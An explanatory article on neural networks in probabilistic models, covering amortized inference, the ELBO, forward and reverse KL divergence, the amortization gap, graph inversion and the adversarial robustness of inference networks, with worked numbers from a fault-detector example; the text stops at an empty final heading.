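# Neural networks inside probabilistic models: amortized inference, learned components and what stays transparent

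## What a probabilistic model makes readable, and where neural networks enter it

A probabilistic model is a mathematical description of a process whose outcome is uncertain. It lists the quantities involved and assigns a probability to each combination of values they might take. Many such models are generative, meaning they describe how hidden causes produce observations. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) states that modelling in the sciences is almost always generative. For instance, an astronomer studying how galaxies form writes down the physical laws under which stars interact and treats unimportant details as noise.

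A generative model is a joint distribution p(z, x) over observations x and latent variables z, which are not observed directly. It is usually written as the product p(z) p(x | z). The prior, p(z), gives the probability of each possible cause z before any observation. The likelihood, p(x | z), gives the probability of each observation x if z is the cause.

Consider a machine with a single sensor. The latent variable is whether the machine has a fault, and the observation is whether the sensor reads high or low. Faults are rare, with a prior probability of 0.01. A faulty machine gives a high reading with probability 0.9, and a sound one with probability 0.05. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the whole joint distribution:

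| | High reading | Low reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |
| No fault | 0.0495 | 0.9405 | 0.99 |
| Total | 0.0585 | 0.9415 | 1 |

An operator would want to know how probable a fault is, given the reading. Bayes' rule gives this posterior probability from the table as p(z | x) = p(z, x) / p(x), where p(x) is the column total. After a high reading, the posterior probability of a fault is 0.009 / 0.0585 = 0.154. This is low for a sensor that catches nine faults in ten, because sound machines are so common that their false alarms outnumber true alarms by more than five to one.

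Suppose a controller shuts the machine down whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.5. Someone who has read the model can predict, without watching the controller run, that one high reading will not cause a shutdown. They can also predict that two high readings in a row will cause one if the readings are independent given the machine's state, because the posterior probability of a fault then rises to 0.766.

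### Graphs and programs

Models with more variables need a more compact notation than a table, such as a directed graph, which has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. The joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its parents, which are the nodes whose arrows point to it. The fault detector has two nodes and one arrow. If an engineer thinks that hot weather also causes high readings, the graph gains a node for the weather and an arrow from it to the reading. Leaving out an arrow from the weather to the fault also makes an assumption, that heat does not cause faults, and a reader who knows the machine can dispute it.

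A probabilistic program is a generative model written as code. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an ordinary program that can also draw values at random from distributions and condition on observations. The fault detector takes three lines. The first draws "fault" with probability 0.01, the second draws "high" with probability 0.9 or 0.05 depending on whether there is a fault, and the third conditions on the sensor's actual reading. The first two lines alone simulate machines. With the third, the program defines a distribution over the random choices that could have led to the reading.

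Code can express models that would be impractical to draw as graphs. Van de Meent and colleagues give the example of Captchas, the distorted images of text that websites use to try to tell people from bots. The programmer writes a generator that draws a random string and renders it with random distortion. Conditioning the generator on a real image yields a posterior over strings. In one of their images, noise makes it practically impossible to tell "aG8BPY" from "aG8RPY", and the posterior reflects that uncertainty. The usual alternative is to collect a very large number of Captchas, label them by hand and train a neural network to read them.

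### Why exact posteriors are usually too costly

The difficulty in applying Bayes' rule is computing the denominator, p(x), which requires summing p(z, x) over every possible value of the latent variables. The fault detector has only two values, fault and no fault. A machine with thirty components, each either working or failed, has more than a billion combinations. There are about 57 billion case-sensitive six-character strings of letters and digits, and a Captcha program also has to consider the ways of distorting each one.

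For continuous variables the sum becomes an integral, which rarely has a closed-form solution. One exception is a coin whose unknown bias has a beta distribution as its prior (a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with two parameters α and β). The posterior is then another beta distribution, and no integration is necessary because each head simply raises α by 1 and each tail raises β by 1. But in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), Kingma and Welling point out that even a neural network with one nonlinear hidden layer in the likelihood makes the integral intractable.

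The model can quickly compute p(z, x) for any single explanation z. To turn this score into the probability of z given x, we have to divide it by the total score of all possible explanations, and that total takes too much computation.

Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior. Some methods draw samples that approximately follow it. Variational methods adjust a simpler distribution q until it is close to the posterior. In their traditional form, both start over for each new observation. Amortized inference avoids this repetition by training a function once, usually a neural network, to map any observation to an approximate posterior in a single pass.

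"Close" needs a definition, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions q and p over the same values,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log [ q(z) / p(z) ].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order, so it is not an ordinary distance. Let p be the fault detector's posterior after a high reading, 0.154 for a fault and 0.846 for none, and let q be the overconfident approximation that gives "no fault" probability 1. With natural logarithms, KL(q ‖ p) is only 0.167, but KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, because q gives a fault probability 0 while p gives it a positive probability. A method that minimizes the divergence in one order can therefore choose an approximation whose divergence in the other order is infinite.

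### Three senses of "transparent"

People often call probabilistic models transparent, in contrast to neural networks. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on AI apply the word sometimes to the computational elements of a model and sometimes to the model itself. For a system built around a generative model, it helps to distinguish three properties.

One is *readable structure*, which means that the variables, their dependencies and the numbers that connect them are written out, and a competent reader can understand them. The fault detector has this property completely.

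Another is *faithful labels*, meaning that the variables stand for what their names suggest. If the sensor responds to heat, and the engineer estimated 0.9 and 0.05 from records in which "fault" meant "the operator felt the casing and found it hot", then the graph is as easy to read as before, but its central node does not represent faults. Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel (2018) write in *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* that when a model's components correspond to concepts in the domain, its predictions can be explained in terms of those concepts. They add that a neural network's parameters are just as opaque inside a probabilistic program as outside one. Researchers disagree about how far labels can remain faithful when networks supply the distributions.

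The remaining property is *predictable behaviour*, which means that what the system does follows from the model. In the fault detector, this requires the controller to compare the model's posterior, 0.154, with the threshold of 0.5. If a neural network supplies the posterior and returns 0.6 after a high reading, the machine shuts down, contrary to the reader's prediction, although the model is unchanged and its label is accurate.

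Conversely, a system can follow its model even when a label in the model is wrong. If the variable "fault" were renamed "phase of the moon", the machine would shut down on exactly the same occasions, because the arithmetic doesn't use the names. So anyone who argues that a system is transparent because its model is legible must also show that the model matches the world and that the machinery that acts follows the model.

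### Creel's levels

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel draws a different threefold distinction, for scientific software in general. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

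In Creel's account, each kind of transparency can fail on its own. Climate models lose functional transparency as programmers add local fixes that make the software work but have no basis in theory. Cosmologists discovered a structural failure when they implemented the same calculation in two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors that their community had not noticed. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, corrupting data in a way that studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal.

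These levels describe computations, whereas a generative model primarily describes the world, so the two schemes do not line up one to one. Readable structure comes closest to functional transparency but does not guarantee it, because a generative model determines which posterior is correct but not how a program should find it. Someone who knows that a program fills in the table above and divides knows its algorithm. If a neural network finds the posterior instead, the engineers know the algorithm that trained it but cannot state the rule it learned. Creel counts this as a lack of functional transparency, even where one could trace every neuron's response to a given input. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, goes further and says that networks also lack structural transparency on Creel's definition. One can inspect all the weights, but nobody can see how they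 implement the learned rule or interpret them in terms of what the network is about.

Faithful labels have no real counterpart in the algorithm or the code, but they do relate to run transparency, which includes knowledge of the data. One of Creel's cases is the software that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, which often relies on the number of prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group than another for the same crime, the number of arrests is a biased measure of crimes. Discovering this bias requires knowing how the data were collected.

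Predictable behaviour depends on all of Creel's levels. The controller has to use the right algorithm, the code has to implement it correctly, and each run has to execute without faults. A memory error that changed the prior from 0.01 to 0.1 would raise the posterior after a high reading to 0.667, and the controller would stop the machine.

One way to trust a component without understanding it is to test it on every possible input. The fault detector has only two possible inputs, so two trials of a network would show what it does with each. This does not scale, because a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10^236 forms. Creel warns that tracing a few paths from input to output does not make a whole system transparent.

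Checking each output by independent means is more promising. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric ones. Its predictions were right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and an analysis of which inputs mattered most helped the mathematicians formulate a conjecture. They could then look for a proof that did not depend on the network. Duede concludes that opacity does little harm when a network is used only to generate suggestions that are justified by other means. A generative model can sometimes provide this justification, because it can with little computation score any explanation that a network proposes. Whether a particular system uses the generative model this way depends on where the network is placed in the system.

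### Five places for a network

An inference network takes an observation and returns an approximate posterior, so the system doesn't have to sum over latent variables. A network can also propose candidate explanations, which an algorithm then uses the model to weight, accept or reject. Inside the graph, a network can replace a lookup table by computing a variable's conditional distribution from the values of its parents. When only a slow simulator links causes to observations, a network trained on the simulator's runs can substitute for the likelihood. A policy network maps an observation or an inferred state directly to an action, such as shutting the machine down, and need not compute the probability of a fault.

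Networks that supply conditional distributions or likelihoods are part of the model and appear in its text as blocks of weights. Inference networks, proposals and policies are outside the model and don't change its text, so their influence on the system's behaviour is easier to overlook.

### Origins

All but the simplest generative models can produce each pattern in exponentially many ways, which makes fitting them to data by brute force infeasible. To address this, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, in *The Helmholtz Machine* (1995), paired a generative model with a second network trained to infer a pattern's causes from the pattern itself. This was perhaps the first use of what later work called a recognition model. Kingma and Welling credit the machine as the inspiration for their own work, but criticize its training procedure, the wake-sleep algorithm, because it is inefficient and does not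 optimize any single objective.

Their variational autoencoder of 2013 removed that defect. It trains two networks on one objective, an encoder, which is the inference network, and a decoder, which supplies p(x | z). The name comes from autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it.

From about 2016, programming languages made such combinations routine. Baudart and colleagues call them deep probabilistic programming languages, meaning that a programmer can specify both neural networks and probabilistic models in them. One of these languages, Edward, first appeared in mid-2016. *Edward* (Tran, Kucukelbir and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a library built on TensorFlow, Google's deep learning framework. *Deep Probabilistic Programming* (Tran, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) uses it to write a variational autoencoder for small images as one short program,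 with a two-layer network for the encoder and another for the decoder. The paper also notes that another language, WebPPL, had gained amortized inference at about the same time.

The ride-hailing company Uber then released Pyro in late 2017. Pyro users write the model as one function and the approximate posterior as another, called the guide. Bingham, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Pyro* that some algorithms treat the guide as the approximate posterior itself and others as a proposal. A guide must accept the same inputs as the model and draw a value for every unobserved variable in the model. The language imposes no other restrictions, so a guide for the fault detector that gave a fault probability of 0.99 whatever the reading would be valid.

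## Inference networks: learning to answer instead of computing the posterior

Pyro accepts any guide that draws values for the right variables, so a guide's accuracy depends on its training. There are two main ways to train an inference network q(z | x). One uses the generative model to score the network's guesses. The other runs the generative model forward to produce observations with known causes and trains the network to recover those causes.

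### The evidence lower bound

To score a guess, one would like to measure KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)), but this formula contains the posterior that is too costly to compute. Kingma and Welling avoid the problem by starting from log p(x), the log evidence, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observation. This number does not depend on z, so averaging it over values of z drawn from q leaves it unchanged. Replacing p(x) with p(z, x) / p(z | x), then multiplying and dividing by q(z | x), splits it into two averages:

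log p(x) = E_q[ log ( p(z, x) / q(z | x) ) ] + E_q[ log ( q(z | x) / p(z | x) ) ]

Here E_q means the average over z drawn from q. The right-hand average is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so the left-hand average can never exceed log p(x). This is why the left-hand average is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. If the model is fixed, so is log p(x), and raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. Computing the ELBO takes only p(z, x), which comes from the model, and q(z | x), which comes from the network.

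Suppose a network for the fault detector returns a fault probability of 0.60 after a high reading, where the posterior is 0.154. The joint probabilities are 0.0090 for a fault with a high reading and 0.0495 for a sound machine with one, so

ELBO = 0.60 ln(0.0090 / 0.60) + 0.40 ln(0.0495 / 0.40) = −3.356.

The log evidence is ln 0.0585 = −2.839. It exceeds the ELBO by 0.517 nats (units of natural logarithm), and this gap is the KL divergence. Further training would lower the network's fault probability from 0.60, because moving probability towards the explanation with the higher ratio p(z, x) / q(z | x) raises the ELBO, and the ratio is 0.015 for a fault and 0.124 for no fault. The two ratios become equal, at 0.0585, when the network returns the exact posterior probability of 0.154. Training can therefore reach the exact posterior without computing p(x).

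Until it does, the controller wrongly stops the machine after one high reading. The ELBO alone would not reveal the error, since a model that gave high readings a probability of 0.035 and had a perfect inference network would also score −3.356. Even the KL gap is a poor guide to the consequences. Moving the output from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the gap only from 0.31 to 0.34 nats, but it makes the controller stop the machine instead of leaving it running.

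In a variational autoencoder, the latent variables are usually continuous, and the encoder commonly returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each. Each training step takes a small batch of observations and draws a z for each from the resulting Gaussian. The decoder then computes p(x | z), and log p(x | z) + log p(z) − log q(z | x) gives a one-sample estimate of the ELBO. Training the encoder requires the gradient of this estimate with respect to the encoder's weights, but the gradient can't be backpropagated through a random draw. The reparameterization trick solves this by drawing noise ε from a fixed standard Gaussian and setting z = μ + σε, which makes z a differentiable function of the encoder's outputs. The same training step also updates the decoder, so the model changes along with the inference network.

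### Training on simulated pairs

Neural posterior estimation turns inference into supervised learning. A program draws a cause z from the prior, then an observation x from p(x | z), and repeats this many times. The network receives each x, and its loss is −log q(z | x), which is small when the network assigns high probability to the z that produced x.

If 10,000 simulated machines fall in exactly the expected proportions, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound. Of these, 90 faulty machines and 495 sound ones read high. The network receives the same input for all 585 high readings, so it gives them all the same output. Its average loss on them is lowest when that output is 90 / 585, or 0.154. An output of 0.60 would raise the average loss from 0.429 to 0.854.

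The increase of 0.425 nats is KL(p ‖ q), called the forward KL divergence; the ELBO uses the reverse, KL(q ‖ p). *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) shows why this relationship holds in general. Drawing x from the model and then z from its posterior gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing z from the prior and then x from the likelihood. The average forward divergence can therefore be written as an expectation over simulated pairs, with the unknown posterior appearing only in a term that does not depend on q.

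This works only if the simulations follow the model. Suppose an engineer wants more faults in the training data and simulates them in one machine out of 13 instead of one in 100. After a high reading, a perfectly trained network would then return a fault probability of 0.60, which is too high under the model's rate of one in 100.

Training on a model's own simulations has a long history. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) points out that this training has the same objective as the "sleep" phase of reweighted wake-sleep, a later version of the procedure used to train the Helmholtz machine.

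Training on simulated pairs requires only that the model can be run, whereas training with the ELBO requires a formula for p(z, x). But the ELBO allows training on any observations, including real ones from a process the model describes imperfectly. Neural posterior estimation trains the network only on data the model can generate, and Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) warn in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* that accuracy degrades when data differ from training conditions.

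### Dropping modes and covering them

If q can take any shape, both objectives reach their optimum when q equals the posterior. Encoders often return something simpler, such as a Gaussian, and then the order of the arguments in the divergence matters. For example, a sensor might measure how far a shaft is off centre but not in which direction. A reading of 3 millimetres fits two positions equally well, so the posterior has two peaks, or modes, at −3 and +3. If each peak is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single Gaussian q can either cover one peak or stretch across both.

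| Shape of q | Reverse, KL(q ‖ p) | Forward, KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, on the peak at +3 | 0.69 | 35.3 |
| Wide, centred at 0 | 5.8 | 1.1 |

The reverse divergence averages log(q / p) over values drawn from q. The narrow Gaussian almost never produces a value near −3, so ignoring that peak adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The wide Gaussian produces many values near 0, where the posterior density is close to zero, which makes log(q / p) large there. The forward divergence averages over values drawn from the posterior instead. Half of these lie near −3, where the narrow Gaussian has almost no density, so its forward divergence is 35 nats.

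*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the same contrast. The best Gaussian under the forward KL divergence has the mean and variance of the whole posterior, while the reverse KL divergence has a separate local optimum near each of the posterior's peaks. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) calls forward KL "mean-seeking" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

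*Globally Convergent Variational Inference* presents the wider posteriors that forward KL tends to produce as an advantage. They do suit an operator who must not overlook an explanation. But the wide Gaussian makes a perfectly centred shaft the most probable case, when it is very improbable under the true posterior.

Such errors can spoil predictions. Mittal and colleagues trained networks with each objective to infer the centres of two clusters from a set of points. Swapping the clusters leaves the data just as probable, so this posterior also has more than one peak. With a Gaussian q and a transformer as the network, the prediction error was 2.50 for forward KL and 0.49 for reverse KL. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower sampling method, scored 0.48. They then replaced the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that turns a simple distribution into a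 more complex one. The error fell to 0.62 for forward KL and only to 0.47 for reverse KL. Most of the forward objective's disadvantage on this task therefore came from fitting a one-peaked distribution to a two-peaked posterior.

### The amortization gap

An inference network can miss the posterior because q has too simple a shape, or because the network picks the wrong q of that shape. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated these errors. Let q* be the best available q for one particular observation, which one can find by optimizing the ELBO for that observation alone. Then

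log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [ log p(x) − ELBO(q*) ] + [ ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q) ].

The left-hand bracket is the approximation gap and the right-hand bracket is the amortization gap. In the fault detector, a single number can represent the posterior exactly, so q* assigns a probability of 0.154 to a fault. The approximation gap is therefore zero, and the amortization gap is the full 0.517 nats.

Cremer and colleagues trained variational autoencoders with Gaussian encoders on three sets of small images and measured both gaps on a sample of the training images. For handwritten digits, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortization gap was 1.34. For pictures of clothing they were 3.06 and 4.22, and for simplified colour photographs 14.75 and 37.47. Most of the error on the clothing and photographs came from the encoder, although researchers had put much effort into more flexible shapes for q.

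In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues kept one trained decoder and paired it with new, deliberately weak encoders. Replacing a Gaussian q with a flow cut the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats and the amortization gap by much more, from 43.22 to 12.86 nats. This unexpected result suggested that flexible shapes had been helping mainly because their extra weights made the encoder better at choosing q.

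A larger encoder also narrowed the amortization gap on training images, but it overfitted and did worse on new images than an encoder with a flow. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argued for restricting the encoder's capacity to keep both the encoder and the model from overfitting.

The measurements come from small networks in 2018 and are weak evidence about the size of the gap in current ones. Later work has kept the definitions and studied when the gap can close at all. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, start from the fact that a network returns the same output for the same input, so the gap can close only if identical observations always have the same q*. Among the models they consider, this holds in general only for simple hierarchical ones, where each observation depends on its own latent variable and on parameters shared by all observations.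 This class includes variational autoencoders. In one linear example, three learned numbers are enough to close the gap for any number of observations.

Hidden Markov models, in which each latent state depends on the previous one, fall outside it. Suppose the sensor reports every hour and faults tend to persist. A high reading is then stronger evidence of a fault when the readings before and after it are also high than when they are low, but a network that receives one reading at a time must return the same probability in both cases. In some time series, also giving the network the preceding observation solves the problem. Margossian and Blei show that for hidden Markov models even a wider input cannot close the gap, however expressive the network.

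Other gaps come from how the network summarizes the data. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) examines networks that infer a function from n points by averaging features of the points. Averaging the features discards information about how uncertain the answer should be, and the resulting gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the network averages products of features instead, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n².

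*From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) splits the error further into what the encoder cannot represent and what it could represent but training has failed to find. Even a tiny network can store one number for each of the fault detector's two readings, so by this division the 0.60 is a failure of training.

One remedy is to start from the encoder's output and improve it by optimizing the ELBO for the observation at hand. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) describes such hybrids, including networks that learn to predict the improvements. In the fault detector, a few optimization steps would bring 0.60 close to 0.154, but would lose some of the speed that amortization was meant to provide. Another remedy uses the network's output as a proposal and corrects it with importance weights.

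### Guide programs

A model with many latent variables needs a q that covers all of them, and the model's own code can serve as a template. In *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman write q, the guide, inside the model. Wherever the program makes a random choice, the programmer adds a second distribution from which the guide draws that choice. The guide therefore makes the same choices in the same order as the model, but neural networks compute its probabilities from the observations. The networks can also take the guide's earlier choices as input, which lets the guide represent dependencies between latent variables.

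A reader can match such a guide to the model line by line and still miss a wrong number, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A variable x is true with prior probability 0.75, and the program observes 0.5 from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean 2 if x is true or 0 if it is false. Ritchie and colleagues write a guide in which x is true with probability 0.475, and describe this as the true posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that x is true is 0.525, and 0.475 is the probability that it is false.

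### Deriving the network's structure from the graph

The programmer must also decide which variables each part of the guide depends on. Reversing the model's arrows so that they run from observations to causes can give the wrong answer. Suppose hot weather also causes high readings and nobody records the weather. One day in ten is hot, and a sound machine reads high with probability 0.32 on hot days and 0.02 on others, which averages to 0.05 as before. A faulty machine reads high with probability 0.9 in any weather. After a high reading, the probability of a fault is still 0.154 overall, but it is 0.028 if the day is hot and 0.313 if it is not, because heat would explain the reading.

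The reversed arrows run from the reading to the fault and to the weather, with no arrow between fault and weather. A network with this structure treats fault and weather as independent given the reading, however long it is trained and however many neurons it has. Even if it gets both individual probabilities exactly right, it gives "fault on a hot day" a probability of 0.086 instead of the correct 0.015.

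In *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference*, Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2018) call an inverse graph faithful if it implies no independence that the model lacks. An inverse that connects every variable to every other is always faithful, but it discards the independences in the model's graph. They therefore also require the inverse to be minimal, meaning that removing any arrow would make it unfaithful.

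Their algorithm, NaMI, first drops the arrowheads and links any two variables that have a common effect, here fault and weather. It then removes the latent variables one at a time. Each removed variable's remaining neighbours become its parents in the inverse graph, and the algorithm links them to each other. Removing the fault first gives it the weather and the reading as parents. Removing the weather next gives it the reading as its parent. One network therefore infers the weather from the reading, and another infers the fault from the weather and the reading. In experiments by Webb and colleagues, minimal faithful inverses led to more accurate inference than earlier rules of thumb.

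NaMI takes a graph with a fixed number of variables. In many statistical models the number varies, because the data come in groups, such as schools, and each group has its own parameters drawn from a shared distribution. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (Habermann, Radev and colleagues, 2026) extends graph inversion to these multilevel models. The method splits each group-level variable into two copies before inverting the graph. If the inverted graph needs no edge between the two copies, the groups are independent given the rest, and one network can process them in turn, however many there are. The method lists the possible inverses and picks the one that allows the most reuse of networks.

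Sometimes no inverse makes all the groups independent. For example, in one data set, 15 annotators outlined skin lesions in 2,394 images, and each measurement depends on an image and a pair of annotators, so the method infers the annotators' effects one after another and then treats each image separately.

Habermann and colleagues trained the networks on simulated pairs and compared them with Stan, a probabilistic programming system whose sampler statisticians use as a reference. The sampling times below are for 4,000 independent draws, or the equivalent in Stan.

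| Data | Groups | Training | Sampling | Stan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of coaching on test scores | 8 schools | 1 minute | 0.04 seconds | about the same |
| Agreement on skin lesions | 2,394 images, 15 annotators | 1.5 hours | 2 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Robin counts in the UK | 6,444 map squares, 82 regions, 31 years | 12 hours | 4 seconds | 35 minutes |

Training saves time overall after about seven analyses of the skin data and, by the same calculation, about 21 of the robin data. The networks typically remain accurate only for numbers of groups similar to those in the simulations. Within that range, the results agreed closely with Stan's, except that for the robins, the estimates of the variation between regions, and between squares within a region, were slightly too low.

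A reader could not have predicted that error from the inverse graph, but can predict other things from it. In the network for the eight schools, the effect of coaching at one school depends only on that school's data and two parameters common to all schools. Once those two parameters are fixed, changing another school's results cannot alter the network's answer for the first school, whatever the weights are. The graph does not determine what the network computes from its inputs. For the original fault detector, the inverse graph is a single arrow from the reading to the fault. This graph is faithful and minimal, and the network that returns 0.60 conforms to it.

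## Inference networks on unfamiliar or manipulated observations

Both ways of training an inference network lower an average error over the training observations, so they barely constrain the network's output for observations that are rare in training. Bayes' rule, by contrast, defines a posterior for every observation to which the model gives a positive probability, however small.

Suppose the fault detector's sensor reports vibration as a number instead of "high" or "low". Readings follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for fault-free machines and mean 3 for faulty ones. With a prior fault probability of 0.01, the log odds of a fault are 3x − 9.1 for a reading x. A fault becomes more likely than not at a reading of 3.03, and at a reading of 10 the odds are more than a billion to one. But a training set of 10,000 simulated machines would almost certainly contain no reading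 above 7 or below −5. The network's output at 10 therefore depends on how its weights happen to extrapolate, and a fault probability of 0.02 there would not increase the training loss.

In *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Blechschmidt, Ernst and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly an inference network did on an unusual observation. Their network infers how a diffusion coefficient varies along a line from 256 noisy measurements. An algorithm then uses the model to accept or reject each of the network's samples, and it accepts more of them when the network is closer to the posterior. The largest network's acceptance rate was 40% to 52% in three test cases but 4.65% in a fourth, where only 0.12% of the two million training observations were more extreme than the test observation. Improvements to the network raised the rate by 9 to 40 percentage points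 in the other cases but by at most 4 in this one, which suggests that the network lacked training data rather than capacity.

An observation can be unfamiliar even when no part of it looks odd. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, inferred ten quantities, each with a standard Gaussian prior, from one noisy measurement of each. If every measurement is 2, Bayes' rule gives each quantity a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. About 3% of simulated data sets lie farther from the centre than this one. Yet a network trained only on simulations returned a posterior with almost zero width.

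### Perturbations chosen to mislead the network

Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, looked for the worst observation close to an ordinary one. Their attacker knows the network and solves

δ* = argmax KL( q(z | x) ‖ q(z | x + δ) ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is its maximum size. The attack takes 200 gradient steps, each of which changes δ to increase the divergence and then shrinks δ if its size exceeds ε. Gloeckler and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 simulations for each of six tasks and attacked 10,000 new observations per task.

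| Task | Unknowns | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with Gaussian noise | 10 | 10 numbers |
| Predator and prey populations | 4 | Both populations at 50 times |
| Epidemic | 2 | Infections at 50 times |
| Epidemic on a map | 2 | Grid of 30 by 30 cells |
| Voltage of a nerve cell | 7 | 200 times |
| Handwritten digits from a trained decoder | 3 | Image of 28 by 28 pixels |

The limit ε ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data. It applies to the whole perturbation, so individual entries change very little. For the digits, the largest perturbation would change each pixel by 0.018 if spread evenly, while the model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel.

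On every task except the linear one, the KL divergence between the network's original and new posteriors was several orders of magnitude larger for these perturbations than for random ones of the same size. As the perturbations grew, the posteriors concentrated on wrong parameter values. When Gloeckler and colleagues ran the simulator with parameters drawn from the new posteriors, the results resembled neither the original observation nor the perturbed one. Parameters drawn from an accurate posterior would have reproduced the perturbed observation.

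In the linear task, the maximum shift in the exact posterior can be calculated, and attacks on most of the well-trained networks stayed close to that maximum, so extreme sensitivity is not inevitable. It is not confined to rare observations either, since some of the most vulnerable ones came from parameter values with plenty of training data nearby. Attacks on different networks for the same simulator also differed widely, which suggests that they exploit the particular network.

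The largest test used a simulator of a crab's pyloric network, a group of nerve cells that produces a rhythm. The simulator has 31 unknown parameters, and each observation is three voltage traces of 800 points each. Gloeckler and colleagues ran eight million simulations and kept the 750,000 that were physiologically plausible. The inference network trained on these fitted unperturbed traces well, but after an attack, traces simulated from its posterior no longer matched the data.

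### Penalizing sensitivity

For a small perturbation δ, the divergence that the attacker maximizes is approximately ½ δᵀ I δ, where I is the Fisher information matrix of the network's posterior with respect to the observation x. This matrix measures how strongly log q(z | x) responds to changes in each entry of x. Gloeckler and colleagues added the trace of I, the sum of its diagonal entries, to the training loss as a penalty with weight β. The trace is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of I, which determines how much damage the worst small perturbation can do.

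In the vibration detector, the Fisher information of the exact posterior peaks at 2.25, when the reading is 3.03. Shifting that reading by 0.1 changes the exact posterior by only about 0.011 nats. A network with a sudden jump in its output would have much higher Fisher information, and the penalty would smooth the jump away. But the penalty also reduces the sensitivity required to match the exact posterior, so it biases a network that was already correct. With a very large β, the network returns the prior, 0.01, for every reading.

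At intermediate values of β, the networks became much more robust and lost only a little accuracy on unperturbed data, but their posteriors were generally too wide. For the crab's nerve cells, simulations from the posterior now matched both the original and the perturbed traces, and the posterior stayed too wide even under strong attacks. On the benchmark tasks, average training time rose from 60 to 250 seconds. Generating attacks during training, the usual defence for image classifiers, took 770 or 2,790 seconds depending on the method. Averaging ten networks or adding random noise to the training data gave little or no protection.

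### Correcting an encoder by sampling from the model

The encoder of a variational autoencoder is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) perturbed images to change the encoder's output as much as possible. The perturbed images looked almost unchanged, but the decoder reconstructed very different pictures from them.

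Kuzina and colleagues' defence uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that step through possible values of z. The rule for accepting a step uses p(z, x), so in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The chain starts from the encoder's output for the attacked image and moves towards latent values that explain the image better. They prove that a sufficiently small perturbation barely changes the model's posterior, so a long enough chain should end near latent values that suit the original image.

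The table gives results for perturbations of up to 0.2 per pixel, without and with the chain. Similarity compares the reconstructions of the original and the attacked image, and is 1 if they are identical. The other columns are for a simple classifier that takes the latent values as input. Kuzina and colleagues attacked this classifier separately.

| Images | Similarity | Classifier, no attack | Classifier, attacked |
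|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.36 → 0.76 | 0.90 → 0.76 | 0.05 → 0.19 |
| Clothing | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.01 → 0.13 |
| Coloured digits | 0.19 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.42 | 0.02 → 0.11 |

The chain repaired many of the reconstructions but few of the classifications. It also lowered the classifier's score on unattacked images, probably because the classifier had learned from the encoder's outputs, not the chain's. In a further test the attacker knew about the chain, and successful attacks became much harder to construct, but Kuzina and colleagues note that they tried only one way of searching for attacks. The defence is also slower, since they ran chains of up to 1,000 steps per image.

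### A misread observation and a wrong model

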